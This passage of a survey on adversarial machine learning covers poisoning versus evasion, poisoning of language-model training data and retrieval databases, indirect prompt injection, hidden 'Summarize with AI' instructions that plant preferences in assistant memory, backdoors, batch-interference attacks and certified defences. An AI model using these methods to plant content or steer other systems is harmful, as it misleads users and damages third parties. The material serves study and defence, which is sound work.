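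The attack succeeded less often when requests were more detailed. Poem titles averaged three words, while the instructions for two story-writing tasks averaged 35 and 56 words. The success rate on those tasks fell to 22.0% and 12.3%. A detailed question about two cars might limit the carmaker's influence in the same way, although the researchers tested only creative writing.

### Whether a question can be a single target

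A malware detector can receive the same file twice, but two people who ask a chatbot the same question will rarely word it identically. The chatbot's input may also include hidden instructions from its developer and earlier messages from the user, so it can differ even when the question is worded the same way. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, so even the same input can produce different answers.

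The earlier definition of targeted poisoning, h(t) = y_d, therefore needs two changes. The single item t becomes a set of prompts T, and the attacker's success becomes an average over that set:

attack success rate = average of S(x, h(x)) for prompts x in T

where S is 1 if the answer contains what the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues define success this way and apply the same measure to prompts outside T to find the collateral damage.

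An attacker can define T by its wording or by its meaning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes texts that contain a keyword, such as a person's name, from texts that share a concept, such as political issues. It uses the term "identity trigger" for attacks in which the attacker leaves the test input unchanged, as the carmaker must.

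The model may learn to respond to a different set of inputs from the one the attacker intended. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, poisoned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters so that it would mislabel texts containing "James Bond". The attack succeeded on 87% of texts with the full name, but also on 43% of those with only "James" and 41% of those with only "Bond". The model mislabelled about 20% of texts without the trigger, so either word alone raised the rate by roughly a third as much as the full name did.

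Some spread helps the attacker, because the poison then works on wordings that the attacker did not predict. In the poem experiment, the poisoned examples for one version of the attack mentioned only seven different years, but the models used an average of 39. Too much spread causes collateral damage, but how much is too much depends on the attacker's aims. If poison about Citroën and Renault also made a chatbot prefer Citroën to Peugeot, an attacker promoting Citroën would have little reason to object, while one who cared only about Renault might see a greater risk of discovery.

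The term "single target sample" keeps its original meaning when software writes the prompt. If a company sends a model the same text every night with randomness turned off, the target is one exact input, much like a file. People word the same question in different ways, so a success rate for typed questions means little unless the researchers specify which wordings they counted.

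## When the attacker controls neither the target nor the training data

If the chatbot searches the web before it answers, the carmaker does not have to wait for the next training run. It can publish a page praising its cars, and the chatbot may read that page when a customer asks for a comparison. This attack changes neither the customer's question nor the training data, so it falls, along with other attacks, in the cell marked "neither attack" in the earlier table.

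### Documents that a model reads before answering

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up relevant texts and passes them to the language model together with the question. Developers use RAG to supply recent or specialised information without retraining the model. A component called a retriever scores each text T in a database against the question Q:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

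Here f_Q and f_T turn the question and the text into lists of numbers, and Sim measures how alike the lists are. The model receives the k texts with the highest scores.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, studied an attacker who can add texts to the database, for example by editing Wikipedia or publishing a website, but cannot read the database or query the model. The retriever must select the planted text for the target question, and the text must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. In a test on 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts, the retriever always selected planted texts that merely repeated the question, but these produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. False claims written without regard to the retriever succeeded 69% of the time, because the retriever selected only about half of them. Texts designed to meet both requirements succeeded 97% of the time.

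The researchers planted five texts for each question and attacked ten questions at a time, so the planted texts made up about 0.002% of the database. On two larger databases, with 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, the attack succeeded 99% and 91% of the time. The size of the database matters little because a planted text competes only with texts on the same subject. In these tests k was also five, and on the first database 96% of the retrieved texts were the attacker's, so the model rarely received a genuine one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the method works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved.

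*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows the attacker one document per question, which presents the false answer as a recent correction to an accepted fact. The attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time, depending on the questions and the model, while PoisonedRAG with one document succeeded 22% to 46% of the time. But the main tests used very small databases. For the questions with the highest success rates, the database held 100 planted documents and 115 to 127 genuine ones, so nearly half of it was false. With 9,139 genuine passages, the success rate was 61% to 63%, but the questions also differed, so the size of the database may not explain the whole gap. All four models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

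A BBC journalist, Thomas Germain, tried a harmless version on live products in February 2026. He published an article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot dog eater among technology reporters and cited a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, its AI search summaries and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, although they sometimes noted that it might be a joke. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to the Namibian Sun's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, a reprint of the BBC article. His article probably had no competing pages on its subject, so getting these products to repeat a false claim about cars would be harder.

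Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) discusses this experiment, but its title is not quite accurate. Developers do not retrain and release their models within a day, so the chatbots must have found the article through live search. Zou and colleagues state that their attack poisons no training data, and *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending RAG, separates attacks on training from "retrieval-stage poisoning", which needs only access to the database. The word "poisoning" has stuck because the attacker adds data in advance and does not change the question, as in training-data poisoning. As in evasion, however, the model's weights stay the same.

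A planted document can also contain instructions to the model instead of false claims, which is known as indirect prompt injection. *RevPRAG* (2024) lists work on it among attacks on retrieval, whereas Zou and colleagues treat it as a different kind of attack because it relies on the model following a command. Lu and colleagues call the two attacks related but distinct. Both attacks require the attacker to place text that the model will read while answering someone else.

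### Other people's inputs in the same batch

A standard image classifier labels each picture separately, so one person's photograph cannot affect the label of another's. Test-time adaptation removes this independence by letting a trained model adjust itself to each batch of unlabelled inputs. This helps when conditions differ from those in the training data, such as when fog obscures every picture from a road camera.

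The simplest form of adaptation changes how the network rescales its features. Many networks subtract a mean μ from each feature z and divide the result by a standard deviation σ:

z′ = (z − μ) / σ

Normally μ and σ come from the training data. With adaptation they come from the current batch, so every image in the batch influences the results for all the others.

Suppose a simple model labels an image "stop sign" if z′ is positive. The target has a z of 6, and the other nine images in its batch have a z of 4. The batch mean is 4.2, so the target's z′ is positive and the model labels it correctly. Now suppose an attacker submits two of the other nine images and chooses ones with a z of 20. The mean rises to 7.4, the target's z′ turns negative, and the model mislabels the unaltered stop sign.

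Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, carried out such an attack on real networks. In each trial they took a batch of 200 images, picked one target and one wrong label at random, and altered some of the other images to make the network give the target that label. They tested six adaptation methods on standard collections of photographs with added noise, blur or simulated weather. On ImageNet-C, attacks with ten malicious images succeeded 93% to 99% of the time. On CIFAR-10-C, ten images gave only 23% to 26%, and the attacker needed 40, a fifth of the batch, to reach 83% to 93%. With 40 images, an attacker who also tried to preserve accuracy on the other images still succeeded more than 75% of the time and lowered that accuracy by about two percentage points.

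Blending the two sources of μ and σ weakens the attack. In the example, if the training mean is 4 and the developer gives it a weight of 0.6, the blended mean under attack is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 7.4 = 5.36, and the model labels the stop sign correctly again. Wu and colleagues found that a weight of 0.6 preserved most of the benefit of adaptation. Using that weight with models trained to resist altered images reduced the success rate of an attack with 20 malicious images on ImageNet-C from 100% to about 20%.

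Their attacker knows the model's current weights and can see every other image in the batch, as a malicious insider might. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, consider this unrealistic for a cloud service. The attacker in their study knows only the model's starting weights and cannot see other users' images. Under these limits, a version of the earlier attack raised the average error on CIFAR-10-C across seven adaptation methods only from 18% to 20%. Su and colleagues' own strongest attack raised it to 36%, but its effect varied widely between methods. The error rate of TENT, an early method, rose from 20% to 74%, while ROID's rose from 16.4% to 17.0%. They conclude that adaptation methods are "more robust than previously believed". However, they measured errors on all harmless images, so their results do not show how often an attacker with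 so little knowledge could make the model misclassify one chosen image.

The two teams also classify the attack differently. Wu and colleagues distinguish it from evasion, because the target stays untouched, and from poisoning, because the attacker supplies only unlabelled test data. Su and colleagues call it "test-time data poisoning". The first description suits attacks on μ and σ, which end with the batch because the system recalculates both values for every batch. The second suits methods that also adjust the network's weights and carry them over to the next batch, so that malicious images can affect people who arrive later. Su and colleagues suspect that the earlier attack owed much of its success to its effect on μ and σ, because the attacker tailored the malicious images to the target's own batch.

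Inputs can also interfere with one another when nothing adapts. A mixture-of-experts language model contains several subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. To use hardware efficiently, some developers limit how many tokens each expert processes per batch:

limit = round(k C N / n)

N is the number of tokens in the batch, n is the number of experts, k is the number of experts per token, and C is a factor that sets how much spare capacity each expert has. If an expert is full, it does not process later tokens.

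*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) demonstrated the risk on Mixtral, an open model with eight experts, two of which process each token. The batch held eight prompts of 12 tokens, so with C at 1.6 each expert's limit was 38 tokens. The attacker wrote seven of the prompts, and the eighth asked for the sum of 1 and 1. Once the attacker's tokens filled one expert, the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

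Hayes and colleagues present this as a toy experiment. Mixtral normally has no such limit, so they had to add one. Before the attack, the model gave the right answer a probability of only 26% and the wrong one about 20%. The attack failed when the limit was half the batch or more, when the target came first in the batch, and when the researchers shuffled the order. The attack altered no weights, so it would not have affected the next batch.

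### Files to which strangers can add text

Some programs routinely write text from strangers into files. A mail program may keep a whole inbox in one file, and a server may log the usernames from failed login attempts.

In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) showed that such text can make an antivirus engine treat the whole file as malware. They demonstrated this on a login log, a mailbox and a browser's cookie store, using a different engine for each. A single email was enough to make the engine treat the mailbox as malware. Depending on its settings, an engine then deletes the file, moves it or blocks access to it.

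The attack depends on signatures that match a short sequence of bytes wherever it appears. The researchers examined the free scanner ClamAV and four commercial products using 9,969 malware samples. On average, 38% of the signatures they identified were byte patterns of this kind. When they placed these patterns in harmless programs, 68% still set off an alarm, ranging from 23% for one product to 95% for another. Only about 5% of the signatures fully overlapped with another company's, so a text could pass one company's scanner at the mail gateway and set off another's on the recipient's computer.

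How to classify this attack depends on what counts as the target. In the spam example, a scanner that deleted the customer's whole inbox file would delete the competing bid with it. If the target is the bid, the contractor controls neither the target nor the training data. If the target is the inbox file, the item the scanner classifies, the contractor controls part of it, and the attack is evasion with very limited leverage. Security researchers seldom call it evasion, because they generally use that word for malware that avoids detection, and here the attacker wants the file detected. Wressnegger and colleagues call these "anti-virus assisted attacks".

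The attack also causes far more collateral damage than a careful poisoner would accept. A mail program can reduce the damage by storing each message in its own file, as Apple Mail does, so that the scanner removes only the stranger's message. The same fix is impractical for logs, which would need one file per entry. Detectors that learn from whole files or watch a program's behaviour are less exposed to the attack.

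The weakness persisted after the 2017 paper. The security company SafeBreach found that text from a website's registration form could be stored in a database and cause Microsoft's scanner to delete the entire database. The same attack worked on Linux systems running Kaspersky's product. According to SafeBreach's slides for the 2024 Black Hat security conference, Microsoft rated the problem as moderate, released a fix that the researchers considered incomplete, and left some of the routes open.

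### Whether two categories are enough

These cases support replacing the old pair with a more general account. Let C be everything other than the target t and the training set S that affects the system's answer, such as retrieved documents, other inputs in the batch and stored memories. The verdict is then

v = F(t, S, C)

Evasion changes t, and poisoning changes S. Attacks through retrieval or a shared batch change C. When an outsider controls part of the target, t splits into the owner's part and the outsider's part. An analyst who lists every input to F and asks who can write to each would find all the attacks in this section, most of which they would miss by asking only about the target and the training data. NIST's separate list for generative systems partly takes this approach by including control of outside resources.

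Extending "training data" to cover C would keep the old division into evasion and poisoning, but "poisoning" would then mean any attack that doesn't alter the target. It would no longer indicate how long the damage lasts or how to repair it. "Training data" already covers the labelled examples that a tabular foundation model receives with each query. Retrieved documents would fit the wider meaning fairly well, and batches less well.

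That information is the best reason to keep the narrower meaning. A company that finds a false document in its database can delete it, and the next answer will not draw on it. But deleting poisoned samples from the training data does not change a model already trained on them, so the company has to retrain the model or return to an older one.

| What the attacker supplies | Which attack it resembles | How long the effect lasts |
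|---|---|---|
| A document in a RAG database | Poisoning, but without training | While the document stays in the database |
| Images that shift a batch's μ and σ | Poisoning in method, evasion in duration | One batch |
| Images that shift weights during adaptation | Poisoning | Into later batches |
| Prompts that fill an expert | Neither closely | One batch |
| Text in a mailbox or log | Evasion with partial control | While the text stays in the file, though a deleted file may be lost for good |

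An attack can also have a lasting effect without the model being retrained. Microsoft (2026) describes companies that hide instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button passes the instructions to the user's AI assistant, where they are meant to store a preference for the company in the assistant's memory. Later recommendations may then favour the company. Microsoft's name for this, "AI Recommendation Poisoning", describes the lasting effect. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* calls it a form of prompt injection, which describes how the instructions arrive, and reports that dozens of companies already use the technique.

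The general account is therefore better for finding attacks, and the old pair of categories is better for estimating how much work recovery will take. A planted text can also move from one category to the other. The carmaker's page influenced answers through search, but if a crawler copies it into a pretraining dataset, it may influence the next model through its weights. Taking the page down will then no longer undo the effect.

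## How the available attack changes the risks and defences of a deployed system

A harmful file that gets past a malware detector harms the company that runs the detector and the people it protects. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* points out that when the detector blocks a harmless app, much of the harm falls on the app's developer. The developer may have no contract with the detector's maker and no access to its training data. The table compares the main cases.

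| Case | Who is harmed | When the attacker acts | How long the effect lasts | Where evidence remains | What repair takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter hides a competing bid | The bidder and the customer | Before a retraining | Until new mail outweighs the poison | Attack emails in the training mail | Remove them and retrain |
| Malware detector learns to block an app from altered malware | The app's developer and users | Before a retraining | Until someone removes the poison | Training files that share the app's rare features | Remove them and retrain |
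| False antivirus verdicts get an app blocked | The app's developer and users | Before anyone collects the verdicts | Until every copy of the verdicts is corrected | Near-copies of the app with conflicting labels | Correct the labels wherever they spread, then retrain |
| Malware author disguises a file | The detector's operator and its customers | After training | Until the detector recognises the disguise | The file and any logged test submissions | Block the file and train on similar ones |
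| Checkpoint mistakes Bob for Alice | Bob and his employer | Before training | Until a clean retraining | Altered photographs in the training set | Remove them and retrain |
| Chatbot learns to favour one carmaker | Competitors and users | Possibly months before release | Up to the model's lifetime | Pages in the training data | More training, or a new model |
| Chatbot reads a planted page | Competitors and users | Before the question | While the chatbot can find the page | The page and the search logs | Remove the page |

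An analyst can take apart a disguised malware file and see what its author added. After targeted poisoning, an analyst will find nothing wrong with the blocked app, because the evidence is in the training set. A company that overwrites its training data at each retraining may destroy that evidence. If it keeps a dated copy of each training set, with the source of every file and label, it can see when the verdict changed and what data had arrived just before. If it also keeps its old models, it can go back to one while it looks for the poison.

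The operator also has less reason to look for this kind of error, because it loses customers when it misses malware, while wrongly blocking an app mostly harms others. A complaints process for outside developers is therefore a practical way to detect poisoning. It would work better if a developer could find out how little training data would have to change to reverse the decision to block its app. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proposes using such a measure to contest a model's predictions. Computing it exactly is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known method is fast on every large problem, and the paper calculates upper and lower bounds instead.

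### Four questions to ask about a system

A company can work out which attacks it faces by asking four questions about each error it fears:

1. Which item would the model get wrong, and what wrong label would it give?
2. Who can alter that item before the model sees it?
3. Who can add or change training items, and who or what decides their labels?
4. How often does the model retrain, and how long does it keep old data?

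The answers show which attacks are possible, how long a poisoner has to wait and how long the poison may last. The company should answer the questions separately for each kind of error, because the answers for malware that gets through will differ from those for a legitimate app that is blocked.

Suppose a malware detector retrains every week on 200,000 files. Most come from customers and VirusTotal, and the detector's maker labels each of these malicious if at least ten antivirus engines flag it. A partner company supplies 10,000 of the files (5%) and labels them itself.

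| | Malware author | Rival firm | Data contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared error | Malware passes | A competitor's app is blocked | Either |
| Can alter the target | Yes | No | Only if the contributor made it |
| Can add training files | By uploading them | By uploading them | Yes, directly |
| Can choose labels | Only by fooling antivirus engines | Only by fooling antivirus engines | Yes |
| Easiest attack | Evasion | Targeted poisoning | Targeted poisoning, or a backdoor for its own files |

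The contributor is the most dangerous of the three. Successful StingRay attacks on Drebin used 77 poison samples on average, which would be less than 1% of this contributor's files. The contributor could also label exact copies of the competitor's app "malicious", which the rival cannot do. The detector's maker could respond by relabelling the contributor's files itself, leaving the contributor in much the same position as the rival.

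A defence against one attacker can help another. If the maker waits a month before training on new files, antivirus companies have time to withdraw false verdicts, which makes the rival's attack harder. But the detector then takes a month longer to learn about new malware, which helps the malware author. The maker could instead keep the weekly schedule and delay only the files that closely resemble a known harmless program.

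### Why a defence against one attack may not stop the other

The best-known defence against evasion is adversarial training. The developer alters training items the way an attacker would and teaches the model to give the altered versions their original labels. The model then tends to give an item the same label after small changes.

Adversarial training relies on the original labels being right. If the training set contains near-copies of a harmless app labelled "malicious", adversarial training teaches the model to call anything close to those copies malicious too, which may include the genuine app.

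Defences against poisoning can leave a model open to evasion. A company can record where its training files came from, check their labels and filter out suspicious ones, but a detector trained on clean data still has a decision boundary that a malware author can cross. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, notes that adversarial training can leave a backdoor undetected, and that removing outliers from the training data does not guarantee that the model's label will stay the same under small changes to a particular input.

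Label checks make poisoning harder. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, five poison samples per target got 74.58% of the harmless targets blocked when the labels came from Microsoft Defender alone, about 16 percentage points more than when they came from 13 engines. With 100 samples per target, the gap shrank to about 10 points. The researchers think the extra changes needed to fool several engines made the poison less similar to the target.

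Filters have a mixed record, as RONI and the defences tested against label spoofing showed, and a filter that stops today's attacks may fail against one designed to get around it. Some researchers have therefore developed defences with certificates, which are mathematical guarantees that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. Some certificates cover limited changes to the input, and others cover limited changes to the training data.

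### How far an input can change

Randomised smoothing provides a certificate against evasion. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and takes the most common label as the answer. A small change to the input can shift the label counts only slightly, because the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs largely overlap.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for Gaussian noise. *Position* (2025), a paper on why certified robustness does not yet amount to security, gives the radius within which the label cannot change as

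r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and p₂ is an upper bound on the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1. Φ⁻¹ of 0.9 is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹ of 0.1 is −1.28, so

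r = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64

The label can change only if the attacker's total change to the image exceeds 0.64. This total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 pixel values, a total of 0.64 is equivalent to changing every value by about three of the usual 256 brightness levels.

More noise allows a larger radius, but only if the model can still recognise the noisy copies. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, meaning that for 49% of test images its answer was correct and no change smaller than 0.5 could alter it. Changing every value in a typical 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet input by a single brightness level produces a distance of about 1.5, which is outside that radius.

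The guarantee is even less useful for malware described by yes-or-no features. Adding one import changes a feature from 0 to 1, a distance of 1, so a radius of 0.64 does not cover a single added import. The malware disguises that worked best against Dautartas and colleagues' detector added 20 or more imports. Noise that randomly switches features on and off suits such data better, because the guarantee is then measured in changed features.

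Recent work has improved randomized smoothing, but the method still reduces accuracy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certification nearly ten times as fast. Guarantees weaken quickly as the allowed change to an image grows. One older method in the paper's comparison had a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 69.8% when the total pixel change was limited to 0.5, and 29.2% when the limit was 3.

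Certificates can also understate how well a model resists real attacks. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a smoothed detector against attacks prepared on a surrogate model. Measured robustness was higher than certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. Part of the gap arises because only measured robustness leaves out inputs that the detector already misclassified before the attack.

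A smoothing certificate guarantees that the label is stable, but not that it is correct. If a company has poisoned the detector to target a competitor's app, the detector may label the unaltered app "malicious" with a large certified radius.

### How many poison samples a vote can tolerate

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a certificate against poisoning for models that train on separate parts of the data and then vote. A fixed rule assigns each sample to one part regardless of the other samples, so a new poison sample can change at most one vote.

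Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning label and n₂ the number for the runner-up. With two labels, the number of poison samples that the vote can tolerate is

(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would not. The difference is halved because a model that changes its vote takes one vote from the winner and gives one to the runner-up.

Suppose 70 of 100 models label an app benign, 30 label it malicious, and ties count as benign. The vote can tolerate (70 − 30)/2 = 20 poison samples. Even if each of the 20 changes a different model's vote, the result is a 50–50 tie and the app still passes. With 21 samples, a rival might get the app blocked. If ties counted as malicious, the limit would be 19.

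This explains why voting did so little in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*. The vote used five models, which can tolerate only two poison samples even when all five agree, while the attack used up to 100 per target. Tolerating 100 would take at least 200 models that all agreed. Each would train on only about 840 of the roughly 169,000 training files and would probably be less accurate.

Levine and Feizi's guarantees are much weaker on harder tasks. For at least half of the test images, they could guarantee the right answer against more than 500 inserted poison images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. The attacks on CIFAR-10 described earlier often used 500 poison images.

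It may be impossible to do much better than partition voting. According to the lethal dose conjecture, if a model needs n clean examples to classify an item correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poison samples roughly proportional to N/n. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that, if the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. An app that resembles few others would then be hard to protect by any method, because a model may need a lot of data to classify it correctly.

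Defenders can get stronger guarantees if the attacker can change only labels. The usual certificate assumes that one poисoned sample always changes a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculated how many changed labels each model could withstand. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten models could tolerate a median of 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for an ensemble of 1,000. A single model trained on all the data did even better in their tests, and for some images its answer was guaranteed to stay the same after 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set.

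These results hold exactly only for infinitely wide neural networks, and approximately for very wide ones. They also assume that the attacker does not change the training items themselves, so the guarantee does not cover a rival who adds altered files to the training set or an attacker who makes small changes to correctly labelled photographs.

Partition voting can also protect against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this protection assumes the trigger would do nothing without poisoned training data. A malware author can break the assumption by making changes that fool models trained on clean data. All the models may share the same weakness, so changes that fool one may fool most of them, and the vote margin gives no protection.

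Partition voting can be adapted to limit the influence of each data contributor. *CARVY-FL* (2026) studies federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and contribute to a shared system. It measures the size of an attack by the number of malicious participants instead of the number of poison samples. The maker of the malware detector could put all of one contributor's files into the same part, so that the contributor could change only one vote however many files it poisoned. This would not stop a rival who uploads files from dozens of accounts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition voting to linked data, such as networks, provided that changing one item does not affect which part another goes into.

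### One certificate for both attacks

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines guarantees against changes to the training data and changes to the test input. The defender separately specifies how many training items the attacker can change, how much each item's features can change, whether labels can change, and how much the test input can change. Allowing no change to the test input describes targeted poisoning, while allowing changes to both the training data and the test input describes a backdoor attack.

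One defence trains thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the training data with added noise, and also adds noise to the test input. The sampling leaves out most of the poison. If 2% of the training items are poisoned, a sample of 50 contains one poisoned item on average. The noise weakens any poison that remains.

In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the method kept a certified accuracy of more than 45% against a backdoor attacker who could slightly alter 2% of the training images and the test image. An earlier method gave no useful guarantee once the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of the training images. A certified accuracy of 45% is still weak for such an easy task.

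The defence also requires a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each experiment on digits and 1,000 for each on CIFAR-10. On the full set of digits, limiting how much each training image could change gave almost no benefit once the attacker could move an image by a distance of 2. The attacker in their framework can alter existing training items but not add new ones, so the guarantee does not directly cover someone who uploads extra files.

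### Whether resistance to evasion makes poisoning easier

Protecting a model against evasion can make it more vulnerable to some backdoors. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) added a small sticker-like trigger to 5% of the training images, all correctly labelled and from the attacker's target class. It then compared ordinary training with adversarial training.

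| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under evasion | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

A certified defence against evasion also raised the backdoor's success on MNIST, from 36.3% to 92.4%. Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a model ignore faint patterns and rely on clear, stable ones, such as a sticker that always appears with the same label.

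In the NeurIPS meta-review (2020), the area chair questioned whether the paper described its findings in the best way. The chair described the main finding as robust models more readily picking up triggers that agree with an image's class, which is narrower than a general conflict between resisting evasion and resisting poisoning.

Granziol (2026) found the opposite effect in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*. The paper's defence, which is closely related to adversarial training, penalises a model for being too sensitive to small changes in its input. It made backdoors less successful on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, especially when the developer also randomly cropped and flipped the training images. But it always reduced accuracy on clean images.

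The difference may come from the labels. Granziol mainly studied mislabelled poison, where the trigger has to outweigh the rest of the image. Making the model less sensitive weakens that trigger. In Weng and colleagues' attack, the trigger and the rest of the image indicate the same label. The two papers also used different defences, so this explanation needs a direct test.

The trade-off may help some defenders. In adversarially trained models, a defence that finds likely triggers and trains the model to ignore them reduced the sticker's success rate on ImageNet from 65.4% to 1.1%. Neither paper shows how adversarial training would affect an attack by the rival, who cannot put a trigger into the competitor's app.

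### Why changing √m examples can be enough

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a limit on how well certain learning algorithms can resist targeted poisoning. The limit applies when the learner is deterministic, meaning that the same training set always produces the same model, and when the training examples are independent random draws from one source. The attacker sees the whole training set, knows the target, and can replace examples with other correctly labelled ones.

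Let ε be the probability that a model trained on a random clean training set gets the target wrong. For any γ greater than 0 and up to 1, there is an attacker who replaces at most

b = √(m × ln(1/(εγ)))

examples and raises the probability of that error to at least 1 − γ.

Take m = 10,000 and suppose that 1% of clean training sets would produce a model that misclassifies the target. To raise this to 99%, both ε and γ are 0.01, so

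b = √(10,000 × ln 10,000) = √(10,000 × 9.21) ≈ 303

The attacker needs to replace about 3% of the examples in a training set of 10,000, but only about 3,035, or 0.3%, in a set of a million. A much lower initial chance of the error helps the defender little. If only one clean training set in 10,000 would produce the error, the attacker still needs to replace only 372 of 10,000 examples.

The proof treats each training set as a point in a space with m dimensions, one per example. A training set is bad if the model trained on it gets the target wrong, and bad training sets have total probability ε. By concentration of measure, almost every point in such a space is close to any set of points whose probability is not extremely small. The probability that a random training set is more than b replacements away from a bad one is at most e^(−b²/m)/ε. Choosing b as above makes this bound equal to γ.

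A second part of the theorem shows that an attacker can make the error certain by replacing √(m × ln(1/ε)) training examples on average, which is about 215 in the example.

The theorem does not show that a rival can easily get an app blocked, because a rival can usually add files but not replace other people's, and rarely sees the full training set. It also gives no guarantee if no clean training set would ever produce the error. The formula gives only an upper limit on the number of samples needed, so the actual number may be far lower. StingRay's successful attacks needed an average of 77 added samples in a training set of 85,148, for which the formula would give about 886 at the same values of ε and γ.

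The original proof showed only that suitable replacements exist. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gave an algorithm that finds them in polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the training set. The algorithm must repeatedly check whether a given training set would cause the error, and for a neural network each check could require a full training run.

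This is consistent with proofs that some learning algorithms resist poisoning. As Etesami and colleagues explain, those proofs either concern learning the parameters of a distribution or limit a classifier's overall error, while the attack makes one chosen error likely. A detector could be accurate on nearly every file and still misclassify the competitor's app.

The same mathematics applies to evasion. If items have 10,000 independent features and the classifier misclassifies 1% of ordinary items, an attacker can make it misclassify 99% of items by changing at most 303 features in each. However, malware features are far from independent, and many of the required changes might break the file.

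### What companies fear and what EU law asks

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations. When asked which attack would affect them most, the interviewees named data poisoning more often than any other. Most of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before most companies used large language models, so the answers may be different now.

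How much people fear an attack doesn't show how often it happens. Spam filters and malware detectors routinely face evasion, because spammers and malware authors have to get past them to make money. Companies have also described poisoning attempts, including the mass reports meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter and the altered clean files that caused Microsoft's false alarms in 2013. Counts of poisoning are probably too low, since a company may treat a wrongly blocked app as an ordinary mistake and never look for the cause.

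Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both evasion and poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. "Where appropriate", the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components, and inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. A provider that relied only on adversarial training, or only on careful checks of its training data, would therefore leave some of these attacks uncovered.

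The article sets no minimum for the certified radius or for the number of poison samples a system must tolerate. It gives little guidance on how to treat someone who influences training through a channel open to anyone, such as a public file-scanning service. For systems that keep learning after release, it separately requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

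Many of the systems discussed here fall outside the requirement. Some uses of face recognition count as high-risk, but an ordinary spam filter does not, and under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. If a malware detector wrongly blocks an app, the app's developer will therefore usually have to rely on other laws or on the detector maker's complaints process.
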